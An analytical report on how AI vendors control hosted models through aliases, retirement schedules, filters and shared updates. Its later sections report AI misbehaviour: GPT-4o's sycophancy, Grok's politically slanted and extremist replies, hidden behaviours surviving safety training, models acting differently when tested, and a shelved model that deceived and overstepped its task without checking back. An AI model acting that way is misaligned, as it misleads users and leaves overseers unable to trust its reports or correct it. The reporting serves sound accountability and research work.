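The hardware can be expensive. The Kimi website describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, as "3T-class", meaning roughly 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, those weights fill 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a leading data-center chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a customer would need at least 11 of them just to load the model. The 9-billion-weight model in Fang's experiment fits easily on one.

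Running private weights also wastes capacity unless many people use them at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 fully uses its chips only when generating more than 2,400 replies at the same time, and that serving a single user could be 100 or more times less efficient. His calculation assumes that each company needs its own full set of weights, so it applies less to adapters, which let many customers share one copy of the base model and add their own small files. The retailer would do best with an adapter on a shared base, or with a small model.

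Some customers could go further and train a narrow model without starting from anyone else's weights. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) built a reranker this way, a component that sorts search results by relevance. They did most of the work on a handful of graphics chips, and their reranker was competitive with those built on open-weight models. But they left out coding and general reasoning, and they call it unreasonable to compete with the frontier laboratories in every area.

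### How few firms, and how far ahead

There are few frontier firms, though the exact number depends on where one draws the line. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025. Patel puts the number of prominent "AI minds" at fewer than five. Epoch AI's figures from spring 2026 are consistent with these counts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a model above 155 on Epoch's capabilities index, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, so the boundary between the groups is uncertain.

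How far open-weight models trail closed ones matters more for vendor leverage than the exact number of firms. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on the Progress Index, a scale the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

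Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, with a score difference similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may better predict performance on new work, since developers can tune a model to a public test. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

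The gap can also widen quickly. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, when it came out in October. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points. Newer closed models probably explain much of the change, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions.

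The best open-weight model can do roughly what the best closed model could do three or four months ago. The retailer would hardly notice the lag. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of this sort of repetitive work. But a software company that needs the newest coding model would be at a disadvantage again after every closed release. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

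### Central points among open models

Open weights remove some forms of control, but open models have their own bottlenecks, and most are distributed through one site, Hugging Face. Using the site's download figures, Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work there, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. The share held by developers outside the top 20 later grew from about 20% to more than half. But Interconnects calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated". The two may be describing different things, because Longpre's figures include image generators and many small specialized models, where hobbyists and community groups are very active.

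The software that runs the models is becoming more centralized too. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined 7,681 accepted changes to the code of llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines and that underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Roughly 800 of the changes were for Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's.

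In February 2026, the program's founding team joined Hugging Face. The same company now hosts the models, employs the program's main maintainers, and benefits from tools that convert and download files from its site by default. Lee and colleagues think this brings Hugging Face close to being a company everyone has to go through. Its position is still much weaker than a closed vendor's, because the program is open source and others can copy it and carry on without Hugging Face.

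Customers depend on the few firms that can afford to train large open-weight models and choose to give them away. They usually cannot rebuild such a model themselves, partly because its developer keeps the training data private. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Developers can also stop publishing weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Moonshot also withheld the weights of its next model, customers running Kimi K3.1 Pro would need another developer to publish an open-weight successor.

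## Who decides when a model changes or is retired

A customer that runs downloaded weights can keep using them unchanged for years. The retailer with the refund problem runs its support assistant on a hosted model, so it gets whatever the vendor serves under the model name its software specifies.

### Aliases and snapshots

The retailer's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API) and names a model in every request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model. Others are aliases, which the vendor can point to a different snapshot without the customer doing anything. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, and gpt-5 is an alias for it.

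The model behind an alias can change frequently. According to Google's developer changelog, gemini-flash-latest switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. A retailer using that name would have had its model replaced twice in four months.

In the best-known study of what such a replacement can do, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the second drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code, so the model had not necessarily become worse at programming. But a customer's software would still have broken if it ran the code directly.

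Customers can avoid this kind of surprise by requesting a snapshot by name, if the vendor offers one. Google says that an "auto-updated" alias on its cloud platform always points to the latest stable version. Its list of these aliases includes gemini-2.5-pro, but the version listed for that alias is also named gemini-2.5-pro, so a customer that wanted to keep one version of the model had no more specific name to request.

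### What a snapshot leaves open

Even a true snapshot fixes only the weights. The vendor still controls much of what surrounds them.

| What the vendor does | Can a customer that has fixed a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Points an alias to a new version | Yes |
| Changes the default reasoning effort | Yes, by choosing the effort itself, as long as the vendor offers the setting |
| Edits its own instructions to the model | Not in a finished product such as ChatGPT; through the API, the customer writes most of the instructions |
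| Adds filters, or routes some requests to another model | No |
| Removes a request setting or a speed option | No, though an older version of the API may keep a setting alive for a while |
| Changes the price | Only if a contract fixes it |
| Retires the snapshot | No, though some customers can pay to postpone it |

Reasoning effort is how much reasoning a model does before it replies. More effort usually gives better answers but takes longer and costs more. Vendors choose different defaults for different models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists the default as medium for the first model and minimal for the second, so a customer that switches between them without setting the level also changes the reasoning effort.

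A vendor can change how a deployed AI tool behaves without changing the model's weights, as Anthropic did with its coding tool, Claude Code. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium because long waits made it look frozen. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the tool clear it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop in quality on one evaluation.

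Anthropic published this account on April 23, after weeks of complaints. The three changes had affected different users at different times, which made them look like one vague decline and delayed the diagnosis. Developers who called the same models through the API were unaffected, because the faults were in Claude Code and related products. A company that had standardized on Claude Code could have kept using the same model and still been affected by all three changes.

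Routing makes it less clear what a model name refers to. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that sends each request to one or the other. They argue that routing, reasoning options and safety mechanisms have become part of what the public takes to be the model. If so, a vendor can change "GPT-5" just by changing which requests the router sends to the slower model.

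The Claude Code changes were mostly mistakes or misjudged trade-offs. Anthropic's hidden limits on rival researchers at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were more serious, though it later reversed the policy. A customer who is openly refused knows to look elsewhere, but one facing a hidden limit cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or the vendor is holding it back. In any test the customer runs, the restriction will look like a weakness of the model. Staying on a fixed snapshot does not help, since the limit can apply from the first day.

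Vendors can announce a change in advance and still leave customers little choice. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), Anthropic removed fast mode from Claude Opus 4.8 on November 30, 2026, a month after announcing the change, though it does not plan to retire the model before May 28, 2027. Anthropic has also dropped the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's replies are, from the newest version of its API. Customers who relied on a low temperature for consistent answers now have to ask for consistency in the prompt.

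A vendor can also change a model's price without changing its name. The introductory price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ended on November 30, and its input price doubled from $2 to $4 per million tokens. The retailer's 2,000-token prompt would now cost $8,000 over a million conversations, up from $4,000. Google had announced the end date when it launched the model on November 10, so customers had notice, but they got less than three weeks at the lower price.

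### How the three vendors retire models

Retirement is the change customers can do least about. Vendors' rules differ in how much warning they give and in what happens to software that nobody updates in time.

| Service | Notice | Requests after retirement | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized variants and image models, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5 and o3: notice on June 11, shutdown on December 11 |
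| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, retired on November 30 |
| Google's developer API | Varied in 2026 from the same day to more than three months | Often go to a newer model at that model's price | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on November 2, rerouted on December 1 |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out; new access ends a month before | Usually fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash: retired on June 1 |

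OpenAI has the longest minimum notice period, but it has not kept to it for every model. It gave developers only three months' notice of the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but cites neither for this shutdown. Governments can also force a faster schedule, as one did by ordering the withdrawal of Fable 5.

Six months is also less time than it seems if the vendor changes its recommended replacement along the way. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5 customers. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer that had finished testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but OpenAI already preferred a newer model.

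Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026. The next model to be retired is Claude Opus 4.5, on January 22. Customers can plan further ahead, though, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, that date is November 9, 2027.

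Google's developer API has been the least predictable of the three vendors' services this autumn. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 with an introductory price that was supposed to last until December 31. On October 8, eight weeks after the release, it announced that requests for the model were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google said on September 18 that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but on November 2 it gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 29 days' notice. It gave even less notice for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google announced on December 1 that it would reroute Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

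Rerouting keeps the old name working while changing the model behind it. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 2.5 Flash go to 3.5 Flash-Lite. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that this is worse for customers than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an error on the first day, while a reroute can go unnoticed. Requests that include settings the new model rejects will still fail. Phone apps are especially exposed, since each copy keeps requesting the old model until its user installs an update.

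Firerun is right about any use where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. If the retailer's assistant starts counting refund days from the wrong date again, it will do more harm than an outage would have. For a tool that suggests product descriptions, which a person reads before publishing, most customers would probably accept the reroute.

When a model changes or is retired can also depend on where the customer buys it. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 16 still list Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on Google Cloud, more than five weeks after the developer API began rerouting it. Anthropic lets Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google Cloud customer pointed out that one of Google's two services showed a retirement date in October and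 the other showed none, and asked whether their policies differed or the documentation was inconsistent.

In March, Google Cloud said it typically released a stable model with a retirement date attached. By May, it was promising to announce the date only after the next stable version came out. This may let a model run longer, but a customer choosing a model today has less information to plan with.

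### GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had built routines around GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its manner. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it had returned to their menus. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

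Developers were in a different position because OpenAI had never removed GPT-4o from the API. In November 2025, OpenAI gave them three months' notice that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the version tuned for chat. VentureBeat reported that the model's API usage was relatively low by then and that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced that schedule on January 29, 2026. According to AI CERTs, a site that sells professional certifications, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, while enterprise customers kept limited access until April 3. Subscribers got 15 days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

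The August episode shows that customers can sometimes reverse a vendor's decision by complaining, even without a contract or a credible plan to leave. But the reversal gave paying users only another six months of GPT-4o, and when OpenAI removed it again, they got less notice than developers, who could cite a written policy. The last general-purpose snapshots in the API will remain available eleven months longer than the ChatGPT version.

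### Knowing that something changed

A customer that cannot prevent a change can at least try to detect it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyzes why that is difficult. Update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work, occurs when an expert cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. The term describes a difficulty in explaining the difference between two versions, rather than the more familiar difficulty of explaining what a neural network does. Someone who understood neither version in detail could still avoid update opacity if they knew what had changed and what that meant for their work.

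People who use a system for months learn when to trust it. The retailer's staff may have found that the assistant is reliable on refunds but not on warranties, and so check only the warranty replies. An update may change which replies need checking, and staff won't be able to tell from the replies themselves.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways this can happen. Nobody may have recorded what changed, or the record may be somewhere the user will never look. It may also be in a form the user cannot apply in the time available, as when a doctor has a long technical note and a patient waiting. Claude Code's users had the first problem until Anthropic published its account, and Google's customers often have the last. A notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash requests now go to 3.5 Flash-Lite is clear enough, but the retailer cannot tell from it whether the new model counts refund days correctly.

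Hatherley also distinguishes changes over time from differences between copies of what seems to be the same system at different sites. Gemini 3.7 Flash was an example of both this autumn, when the same name referred to different models on Google Cloud and in the developer API.

Customers can narrow the gap by keeping a set of their own test cases and running it against each version. In a forum thread from July, *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one customer reports that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on its internal tests even after it rewrote its prompts. A second says that even the closest model in speed and performance, 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell far short of the old one. Neither published any numbers, and people who are happy with a new model rarely start a thread about it. Still, these tests measure what matters to the two companies, and a higher score on a public benchmark would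 not make up for worse results on them. A better model can also be as disruptive as a worse one if a customer's system depends on consistent output. Another Google customer, which uses a preview model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, writes in a forum thread about that model's retirement schedule that even minor changes put its whole system at risk.

Testing works best when a new version has a new name and a known start date. It works poorly for unannounced changes to instructions or filters, because the customer has no reason to run the tests that day. The retailer could run them every night, but would then have to distinguish real changes from the ordinary variation in a model's replies.

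Ferrario and Hatherley propose tracking a system on several measures, such as accuracy and robustness, and alerting each group of users when a measure passes a threshold that matters for their work. They don't think vendors should announce every change, because users would stop reading and miss the important notices. Their proposal suits a hospital system with one purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the vendor does not know that a customer cares about delivery dates, for example, and so cannot set a threshold for them.

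### The case for frequent updates and retirement

Vendors can answer much of this by pointing out that most customers want most updates, and that the new model is often better and cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for the retired Sonnet 4.5. Digital Matters notes that newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, which reduces the saving on input from a third to about 13%. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject stopping updates altogether, because a model that never changes becomes less suited to its surroundings over time.

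Keeping every version available would be expensive because a model occupies chips even when few people use it. A little-used old version therefore wastes capacity, just as a private one does. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason in September when it limited its 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

The safety argument is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe newer models as safer, and a vendor has to monitor every old version it keeps running and defend it against misuse. But Anthropic also lists safety risks among the downsides of retirement, along with the loss to researchers who need an old model to finish or repeat a study. It has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point. A vendor that keeps the weights can bring a model back if someone pays for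 the chips, so retirement is a reversible decision about capacity.

Cost is therefore a good reason to retire models, but not to retire them abruptly. OpenAI gives six months' notice for most of its main models, and keeping a little-used version running for a few more months is a small expense for companies of this size. Cost also does not explain why Anthropic hid its limits on Fable 5, or why Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it announced the change.

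Retiring a model can also weaken a vendor's leverage over its customers. Suppose the retailer would have to spend $80,000 to move to another vendor, including $30,000 on testing. Once its current model has a shutdown date, the retailer has to spend about $30,000 on testing even if it stays, so leaving costs only about $50,000 more than staying, and the retailer has more reason to look at competitors. A short deadline has the opposite effect, because the vendor's own replacement usually needs the fewest changes to the customer's software, and with 29 days left the retailer is unlikely to try anything else.

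## When one update reaches every customer

Premise 5, that one update reaches all of a vendor's customers, is not strictly true, because some customers stay on a fixed snapshot of the model. But new filters and routing rules can still reach those customers, and most people who use a finished product such as ChatGPT get whatever version the vendor serves. A vendor can therefore change what a very large number of people receive within a day or two, by accident or on purpose.

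The people affected by a faulty update tend to get the same error. If a thousand retailers employ their own support staff, some staff will misread a refund deadline on any given day, but their mistakes will vary and affect different shoppers. If the retailers all use one model and an update makes it wrongly count the refund period from the day of purchase, they all start turning away the same kind of shopper on the same morning.

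### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of suffering a harmful change in any month. If the changes occur independently, the expected number of customers affected is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how much a typical month differs from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Nearly every month will bring between 2 and 20 cases.

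Now suppose the harm comes from one update that all the customers share. The expected number is still 10, but in 99 months out of 100 nobody is hit, and in the other month everyone is. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

Real markets fall somewhere between these extremes. If several vendors have equal shares and their updates fail independently, the standard deviation is about 100 divided by the square root of the number of vendors. Four vendors bring it down to 50, and it would take 100 of them to bring it down to 10. Weak links between customers also matter. With n customers, a probability p of harm, and a correlation ρ between any two customers' outcomes,

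standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

In this example, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the figure from 3 to about 32.

A single retailer has little reason to care whether its system fails at the same time as others, because its own risk is 1% a month either way. It might even prefer to fail alongside its competitors, since its shoppers would then have nowhere better to go. The harm falls on the shoppers and on whoever has to deal with 1,000 failures at once. Businesses choosing AI systems for themselves will therefore probably buy less variety than would be good for everyone.

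### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works properly.

In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would assess those remaining afresh and might correct a mistake in the list.

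Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which larger errors are less likely. The firms' expected gains are as follows.

| A firm's choice | Its rival ranks for itself | Its rival uses the algorithm |
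|---|---|---|
| Rank for itself | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Use the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 it would get if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some algorithm has this effect, provided the errors in the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions.

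The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. In this example it is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models.

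An average can also hide what happens to particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues examined whether sharing an algorithm leads to the same people being rejected everywhere, which is known as systemic exclusion. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they extended the concern about monoculture to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on, and argued that a shared base model carries its biases into every product built on it. If so, someone could apply to ten employers that use different screening products built on the same model and face the same bias each time.

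### What tests on language models found

Buying from different vendors may provide less variety than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

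Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which models ranked 60 real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, it would have been 75%, because the same quarter of applicants would have got all the interviews. Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so not every exclusion was an error.

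The results were more favorable to monoculture when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the applicants that model favored had several offers to choose from. The firms hired best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of models picked at random. Accuracy mattered more than variety, which suggests that the retailer should not pick a less accurate model just to avoid using the same one as other firms.

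A later paper questions whether the models are as alike as these agreement figures suggest. Researchers often compare two models' agreement with the level their accuracy alone would predict. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right. They will then agree on 76% of questions, even if they are unrelated, because the questions vary in difficulty.

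Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two sets of questions, adjusting for how hard each question was. Most of the apparent similarity shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But a second experiment showed that this kind of adjustment can hide real monoculture. When the researchers examined only OpenAI's models, the adjustment attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions, so the models looked unrelated. Their similarity reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right for the full set of models. The studies therefore show that models often fail on the same questions, but not how much of this is due to the models and how much to the questions.

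*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For such tasks, vendors could in principle offer customers different models without losing accuracy, though each extra model would take up more chips.

Similar errors give a vendor the power that premise 5 describes only if the vendor also controls the copies people are using. If every retailer ran the same downloaded open-weight model, they would all make the same mistakes, but nobody could change the model for all of them at once.

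### The GPT-4o update and the Grok instructions

OpenAI and xAI both made changes of this kind in 2025 and later explained what had happened. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

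OpenAI had retrained the model with several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy for release decisions. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

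The other three changes were to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, another instruction made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. In July, an update inserted outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of other users' posts, and Grok began praising Hitler.

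| Change | People reached | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No published count; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users | About five days, from the start of the release to the end of the rollback | Some testers before release; users and staff afterward |
| Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | No published count | Length not stated; xAI reversed it when users pointed it out | X users who read Grok's published instructions |
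| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | No published count | About a day | X users who got irrelevant replies |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | No published count | 16 hours | xAI staff, by their own account; the posts were public |

The 500 million figure comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, so it is better read as an upper limit on the number of people who received the update. The May and July timings come from Newsday (2025) and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which both quote xAI. Grok's reach is especially hard to estimate because people who never asked it anything can read its public replies on X.

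Only the GPT-4o update changed a model's weights. The February and May changes were edits to Grok's instructions, and xAI also blamed instructions for the July posts, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. A vendor could edit the instructions of a continually learning model just as easily. The ability to reach every customer with one update, like most of a vendor's powers, therefore comes from hosting the model rather than from static weights.

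### Hidden preferences

More troublingly, someone could give a model a preference that its users don't know about, such as for one company's products or one side of a political dispute. A vendor could do this as policy, an employee could do it without permission, or a government could order it.

Vendors have the technical means, as Anthropic showed with its hidden limits on helping people develop rival models. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), listed three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, or adding a small set of extra weights of the kind used in low-rank fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

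A limit that narrow is hard to find by testing. If a customer sent 1,000 requests that resembled Anthropic's overall traffic, there would be a 74% chance that none triggered it. The customer would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to recognize one weakened answer among thousands of normal ones.

Outsiders found out because Anthropic disclosed the limits in a paragraph of its 319-page system card. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the June 9 release and that Anthropic had reversed the policy by the next day. Flagged requests now go visibly to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change.

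Anthropic also said why it had hidden the limits, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, it said, while hidden ones can be narrower and wrongly catch fewer requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* takes the concern about probing seriously, since automated attacks on safeguards often rely on information about which attempts were blocked. But the essay adds that users can't report mistakes they can't see. The vendor then has less information for correcting a hidden safeguard and could widen its scope without anyone outside the company noticing.

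Commenters on the essay disagreed about how well such a limit would stay hidden. One thought a well-funded rival would work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare it with. The second argument is stronger when a model is new and customers know least about what it can do.

This example also shows that a vendor can change a model for every customer without gaining leverage over any particular one. If the vendor makes the model worse for everyone, it gives each customer a reason to leave. To put pressure on a particular customer or group, it needs a targeted change, as Anthropic's limits were.

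Researchers have studied detection by planting hidden behaviors in models and then trying to find or remove them. They have generally found that such behaviors can survive ordinary safety training, and that tests miss behaviors they don't trigger. Auditors do better when they can examine a model's weights and training data than when they can only send it requests. No existing method can certify that a large model is free of hidden preferences.

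Behavioral tests can also mislead because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's system card reports significant rates of such awareness in the model behind Fable 5, and this awareness is not always stated in the model's output. Anthropic could look for it inside the model, but customers of a hosted model can't. Wei and Shu call this kind of gap "audit asymmetry" and warn that armed forces may be unable to work out why a supplier's model suppressed or altered an output.

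There is much less evidence that anyone has secretly built in a preference. The February Grok instruction comes closest, because it protected the company's owner and the president from criticism. xAI said Musk was not involved and the employee had acted without asking anyone. It also described the May change as unauthorized. If those accounts are accurate, people inside one vendor twice changed what its chatbot told the public about politics without the company's approval. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a vendor secretly trained a political preference into its weights, or that a government ordered one.

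That is weak reassurance, because badly hidden changes are the easiest to discover. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, tested Grok in May by asking about a photo from a dog show. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the South Africa answer and by mistake made it appear far too often. If it had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, many users might have taken it for the model's ordinary answer.

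Users could already read Grok's instructions in February. After the May incident, xAI also began posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review and comment on each change. Publishing the instructions makes it harder to edit them secretly, but it does not reveal any preferences in the model's weights. It also did not prevent the July failure, when a change elsewhere in the software reactivated old instructions.

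### Repairs and release decisions

Central control also lets a vendor repair a fault for everyone quickly. OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy by editing ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. If 1,000 companies had each run their own copy of the faulty model, each would have had to learn about the problem and install a fix.

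In the earlier example, suppose a vendor repairs a shared fault in five days, while customers running separate copies take 30 days each. The shared model then causes an expected 1% × 1,000 × 5 = 50 customer-days of harm a month, compared with 10 × 30 = 300 for the separate copies. Customers are better off on average with the shared model, even though a bad month causes 5,000 customer-days of harm. The value of this trade depends on whether a few very bad days do more damage than the same harm spread out, and on whether the vendor wants to make the repair.

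Having many users can also make a rare fault easier to notice. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, it will occur about once every 100 days at a retailer with 1,000 conversations a day, but about ten times a day across 1,000 such retailers. Someone still has to recognize those cases as errors and connect them. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, and Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on such risks, warns in *AI Model Updates* (2026) that businesses often miss changes in behavior after an update. Gartner also acknowledges that even continuous testing detects a problem only after the system has made some bad decisions.

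Ideally, the vendor catches a fault before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could block a release even when trial users liked the model. In September 2026, it canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorized scope and of reporting what it had done.

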